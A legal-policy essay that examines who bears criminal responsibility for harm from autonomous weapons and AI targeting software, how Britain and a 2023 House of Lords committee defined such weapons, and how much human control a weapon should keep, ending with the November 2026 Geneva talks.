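Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, also reject JCE III, partly because the ICC has never applied it. They focus mainly on software that recommends targets to people, such as the Lavender system Israel used in Gaza. Israeli analysts reportedly often spent only twenty seconds checking each person Lavender marked. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat such software as a "digital subordinate" and developers, procurement officers and operators as its commanders, alongside military officers.

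Commanders are liable if they failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes. If this rule were applied to software developers, the commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test software properly. Because "should have known" is a negligence standard, the rule would be much harsher on developers than Winter's proposal, which requires them to have been aware of the risk.

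Alessandra Spadaro, a law professor at Utrecht University, stated the obvious objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. Commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, but a machine cannot commit a crime, as Coco points out. Commanders are also liable only if they have effective control over their subordinates, and Clara could not have stopped the drones and did not know where they were.

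Scharf and Bazzy also propose to treat developers as accessories of a "digital co-perpetrator". Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The ICC convicted him in 2014 under a rule on people who contribute to a group's crime. But the rule refers to a "group of persons". Katanga also knew what the attackers intended, and a drone has no intentions to know. The rule is more useful where the group is human, as in the general's plan to expel the villagers. In such cases it may serve prosecutors better than JCE III, because it is already in the Rome Statute.

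### Programmers as perpetrators

Bo's 2024 chapter examines direct perpetration, which Winter had set aside. Bo asks whether a programmer had control over the risk that caused the harm, meaning that the programmer could foresee the risk and that preventing it was part of the job. Harm from a badly designed target-recognition algorithm could meet this test, but harm from training data mislabelled by another company, or from an enemy jamming the weapon's signals, usually would not.

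This approach does not require a criminal plan or a guilty soldier. Anna could be liable even if the war was lawful and the colonel made an honest mistake, as long as her own state of mind was culpable enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether the ICC would. Negligence is not enough for a war crime, so Bo's approach would not cover a programmer who was only careless.

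Winter accepts that a developer who recklessly programmed a weapon could be liable, but thinks this unlikely. Yet in discussing awareness, he describes programmers who know that their weapon may kill civilians and carry on anyway. That is close to recklessness, and it supports Bo's approach better than his own. Much would depend on what the programmers did with their knowledge. If Anna warned the colonel that the software missed people indoors, she left the colonel to decide whether to use it, whereas hiding the test results would have taken that decision away.

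Heller compares the machines with real soldiers and is less troubled by the gap. Soldiers who kill civilians through an honest mistake already go unpunished, and he thinks autonomous weapons raise a new concern only if they make such cases more common. Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that the existing gap is not inevitable either. A strike can go wrong through poor data, faulty software and a rushed commander, and each person involved can blame somebody else. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so no court had ruled on any of these theories.

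## How much control people should keep

Any rule about human control has to specify which weapons it covers. In the 2020 article on distinction, Winter suggested that a cynic might think states chose very demanding definitions of autonomy so that they would only have to regulate machines that did not yet exist. Britain had one of the most demanding definitions.

### The British definition

The Ministry of Defence used to define an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", as Army Technology reported. The ministry called a weapon automated if it merely followed programmed rules to a predictable result. The American and ICRC definitions that Winter has used are much less demanding, because neither requires understanding.

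The choice of definition affects which weapons a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover. The Phalanx guns on Royal Navy ships can shoot down missiles by themselves, so they are autonomous under the American and ICRC definitions. Under the old British definition they were only automated, because they cannot understand their commander's intent, and a treaty using that definition would not have covered them.

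In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the ministry's definition and warned of "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist and witness to the committee, thought the definition was far too demanding because it required awareness and intention. The campaign group Article 36 said in *Lords AI committee* that the definition belonged to "the realm of science fiction".

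Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, later gave the Lords evidence that partly supported the cynic's view. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he recalled that Britain and the United States had sometimes described the same systems in opposite ways. One said it used them under human supervision, while the other said it did not have them and never would. A demanding definition made such denials easier, though his evidence doesn't prove that anyone chose one for that purpose.

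In 2023 Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, and Lubell was not sure it needed one. Most definitions cover radar-homing missiles that armed forces have used since the 1980s, and they focus on autonomy when AI may be the greater worry. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London gave the example of software that identifies a target for an ordinary fighter jet to bomb. The software influences who dies, even though no autonomous weapon is involved.

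Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, preferred a broad definition with different rules inside it. States would ban weapons whose effects people cannot predict and control, and weapons that target people. They would regulate the rest, including air defences on warships, by limiting their targets and where and for how long they could be used. Hinds has the better answer to the cynic, because states have less reason to define their existing weapons out of a category if inclusion does not mean a ban. Lubell himself accepted that a treaty on a particular class of weapons would have to define that class.

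### Winter's evidence to the Lords

Lubell, Murray and Hinds were speaking to a new Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, whose inquiry ran from 1 February to 23 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Newcastle Law School says that Winter gave oral evidence in February and also sent written evidence on the need for meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to answer for its attacks.

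The public record does not support the February date. The committee held its first public session, numbered "Evidence Session No. 1" in the official transcript, on 23 March, with Lubell, Hinds and Murray as the only witnesses. House of Lords transcripts show that Winter was not a witness on 30 March, 20 April, 25 May, 22 June, 29 June or 7 September either, when the committee finished by questioning the defence procurement minister. He could have appeared at one of the other six of the thirteen sessions, all held between late April and late June. He may also have spoken to members privately in February, since the chair specifically called the March meeting the first *public* one, and the university might have described that private briefing as oral evidence.

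The written submission is more plausible, because the committee invited anyone with views, expert or not, to write in by 10 April, according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*. But Newcastle does not quote from Winter's submission or identify any passage in the committee's report that relies on it.

Newcastle nevertheless credits Winter's "detailed insights" with leading to specific recommendations, and lists four: Britain should lead efforts to regulate AI in warfare, work with other countries to keep AI out of nuclear command, define autonomous weapons, and ensure meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life. The committee chose the same four proposals as its headlines in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). Winter may well have argued for all of them, but so many people gave evidence that we can infer little from the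 match about any one person's influence.

The committee's definition of fully autonomous weapons is the best place to look for Winter's influence, because its wording is distinctive. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from an operator. This is very close to the American definition Winter had been using since 2018. However, Britain had backed a joint paper in Geneva in 2023 with a matching definition, as Article 36 (2023) pointed out. The committee could have taken the words from that paper, from the Americans or from Winter. The university claims that he influenced the report, but nothing in the public record confirms it.

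### The committee's report and the government's reply

The committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December 2023. Besides the definition of fully autonomous weapons, it proposed one for "partially" autonomous weapons, which make some of the decisions involved in finding and attacking a target. It wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, especially when a weapon selects and attacks targets. It also wanted operators to have enough training and confidence to override the machine.

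Rishi Sunak's Conservative government refused to adopt any definition in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, published in February 2024. Its main reason was that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a threat to British defence interests during the war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do. A ban using that wording might cover a weapon even if its users had disabled its autonomous functions.

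The second objection is reasonable, but it applies only to a badly drafted ban. Hinds had already shown the Lords how a state could define these weapons broadly and still permit most of them. The first objection comes close to what Winter's cynic suspected. The government declined to define autonomous weapons because a definition might lead to rules about them, although it had supported a definition in Geneva less than a year before. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had proposed the inquiry, argued that without a definition the government could keep asserting that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

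The government and the committee used similar words about human control. The government promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. But it defined involvement broadly, to include testing, operator training, setting the weapon's parameters and investigating afterwards. A drone that nobody could recall after launch might meet this standard, because people had tested it and chosen its search area, and would study the results. The government reasonably said that a fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a city, but it set no minimum level of human control for either. The committee had itself found a minimum hard to define, though it gave more weight than the government to control at the moment of attack.

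Winter's forthcoming Routledge chapter on British policy has the subtitle "Diluting the Level of Required Human Oversight", so he evidently thinks Britain is asking for less oversight than it should, or than it once did. The text is under embargo until publication, and the subtitle doesn't show which policy he means or what stricter standard he is comparing it with.

### The July 2026 commentary

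Winter sets out his own standard in his July 2026 commentary for JURIST. He begins by complaining that the law has not settled who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, but the rest of the commentary is about supervision. The two subjects are connected, since it is easier to blame an operator who could have stopped an attack. Winter does not make that argument, nor does he discuss the danger that an operator with a stop button and two seconds to press it could end up answering for a designer's mistake, somewhat as the safety driver did in the Uber case.

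His examples of current technology do not closely fit the definition he quotes. The US Marine Corps chose a system called Bullfrog that month, which detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Winter does not say whether a person still has to fire. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, is software that connects sensors, weapons and commanders. The head of Palantir's British and European operations called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. Maven is a good example of Murray's point about AI outside the weapon itself, but the conditions Winter then recommends apply to weapons.

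Winter quotes two scholars who would allow machines more freedom. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland finds no rule of IHL that necessarily rules out "a degree of reliance on machines", and thinks people may have to step in far less often with autonomous weapons. Shin-Shin Hua, a Cambridge scholar, calls such weapons strong candidates to replace human operators, because they can base decisions on large amounts of data.

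Winter replies that most states and scholars disagree. That may be true, but McFarland is making a claim about what the law requires, and disagreement from most commentators doesn't refute it. A better reply would start from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Hinds told the Lords that operators who cannot monitor a weapon and intervene cannot prevent an unlawful attack. Even this does not show that constant control is required, because armies lawfully fire shells that nobody can call back. The strength of Hua's argument depends on the task. More data may help a machine spot a missile launcher, but it is less likely to show whether Winter's toy-factory worker has gone home for the night.

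For the form that supervision should take, Winter relies on a text that the chair of the GGE produced in April 2026. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and sets five conditions. They are easier to follow with an example, such as a drone that an officer sends to destroy tanks in a valley:

- The drone must operate under a responsible chain of command, so the officer answers to someone for using it.
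- People must be able to anticipate and control its effects, which means knowing what it is likely to do if it meets a tractor.
- It must not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by deciding to attack lorries as well.
- Someone must be able to deactivate it in time.
- It must stay within a defined area, in this case the valley.

Winter thinks a weapon that fails any one of these is arguably beyond appropriate supervision. He adds that the operator should be able to intervene, a requirement he finds missing. Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University had collected other scholars' versions of this idea. Some want a power to cancel, suspend or modify attacks, some want "sufficient time" to act, and some want the weapon under direct control "at all times". Winter ranks these from weak to strict and prefers the stricter ones.

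The scale combines two separate questions, what an operator can do and when. An operator might be able to cancel an attack at any moment but never redirect it. The fourth condition already covers one form of intervention, switching a weapon off. Winter's real addition is the requirement that a person always be able to stop one attack without ending the mission.

He is also inconsistent about how much control he wants people to keep. In the body of the commentary, he wants supervision throughout the operation "coupled with the ability to intervene", but in the conclusion he describes "direct control" as the safest option. A supervisor can watch a drone choose its targets and stop it when it chooses badly. If an operator controls the drone directly the whole time, it is close to an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft, and there is little point in making it autonomous.

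### Bias as a reason for constant control

Winter's main reason for the stricter approach is the risk of bias. Palestine warned the GGE in 2023 that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy" and attack men who were not lawful targets. Other states warned that programmers encode their own prejudices in software, consciously or not. Winter adds that a machine might identify someone as a combatant partly because of skin colour.

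These are serious risks, but it isn't clear that an operator would remove them. If the prejudice came from people, the operator may share it. The operator may also trust the machine too much. Israeli analysts reportedly spent twenty seconds checking each of Lavender's targets, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, so the human check applied the same assumption that Palestine feared.

Bias is also hard to see in a single case. Suppose that software wrongly identifies 2% of civilian women and 8% of civilian men as fighters. An operator looking at one man on a screen cannot notice the difference, but someone who tests the software on a thousand civilians of each sex will find about 20 errors for the women and 80 for the men. The Lords committee recommended checks of this kind through continuous audits and independent certification of training data. It also recognised that real battlefield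 data is scarce and that outside suppliers may not let anyone inspect theirs.

Human supervision can catch errors that an audit misses, such as targeting a child with a toy gun, if the operator has a clear picture and time to look at it. Bias over sex or skin colour does not arise with a weapon that only shoots at missiles or drones. Bias is a reason to restrict weapons that target people, and the ICRC's proposal to ban those weapons would deal with it more directly than a rule about operators.

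### Speed and jamming

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who must approve every shot has one second per missile. A supervisor could still switch the defences off if an airliner appeared, but a ship whose operator directly controlled every shot would probably be lost. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces who sat on the committee, thought delegating to a machine was "a far better option" when time is short and there is no risk to bystanders.

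Hinds warned against treating speed as a benefit in itself, because a process too fast for people to follow is also too fast for them to stop. Her warning matters most where civilians are present. If an army has to slow down in a town to check its targets, the duty of precaution already requires that delay.

Jamming is a harder problem for Winter, who had pointed out in 2018 that a weapon may lose contact with its operator. If a drone must always be under direct control, it has to stop attacking when the signal fails, so an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Fibre-optic cable, which both sides in Ukraine have used to steer drones, resists jamming but limits their range. The chair's five conditions work better under jamming, because commanders can fix the mission and the area before launch, and a timer can shut the drone down without a signal. But nobody can call off a jammed drone if a school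 bus drives into the valley.

For a drone hunting people in a town, that trade-off is not worth making, and Winter's rule is sensible. But the rule is much too strict for a ship's missile defences, and the commentary would be stronger if Winter had excluded them, as he did in 2018.

### The Geneva talks in late 2026

The five conditions are not binding. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including Britain, told the GGE to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Before the parties met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that they would consider what could form the basis of one. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block a decision.

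Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban and settled for further talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reported that the deal left open whether any future rules would be binding. Winter had written in July that most states wanted to keep human supervision. He may be right, but states can favour supervision in principle and still refuse a treaty that requires it.
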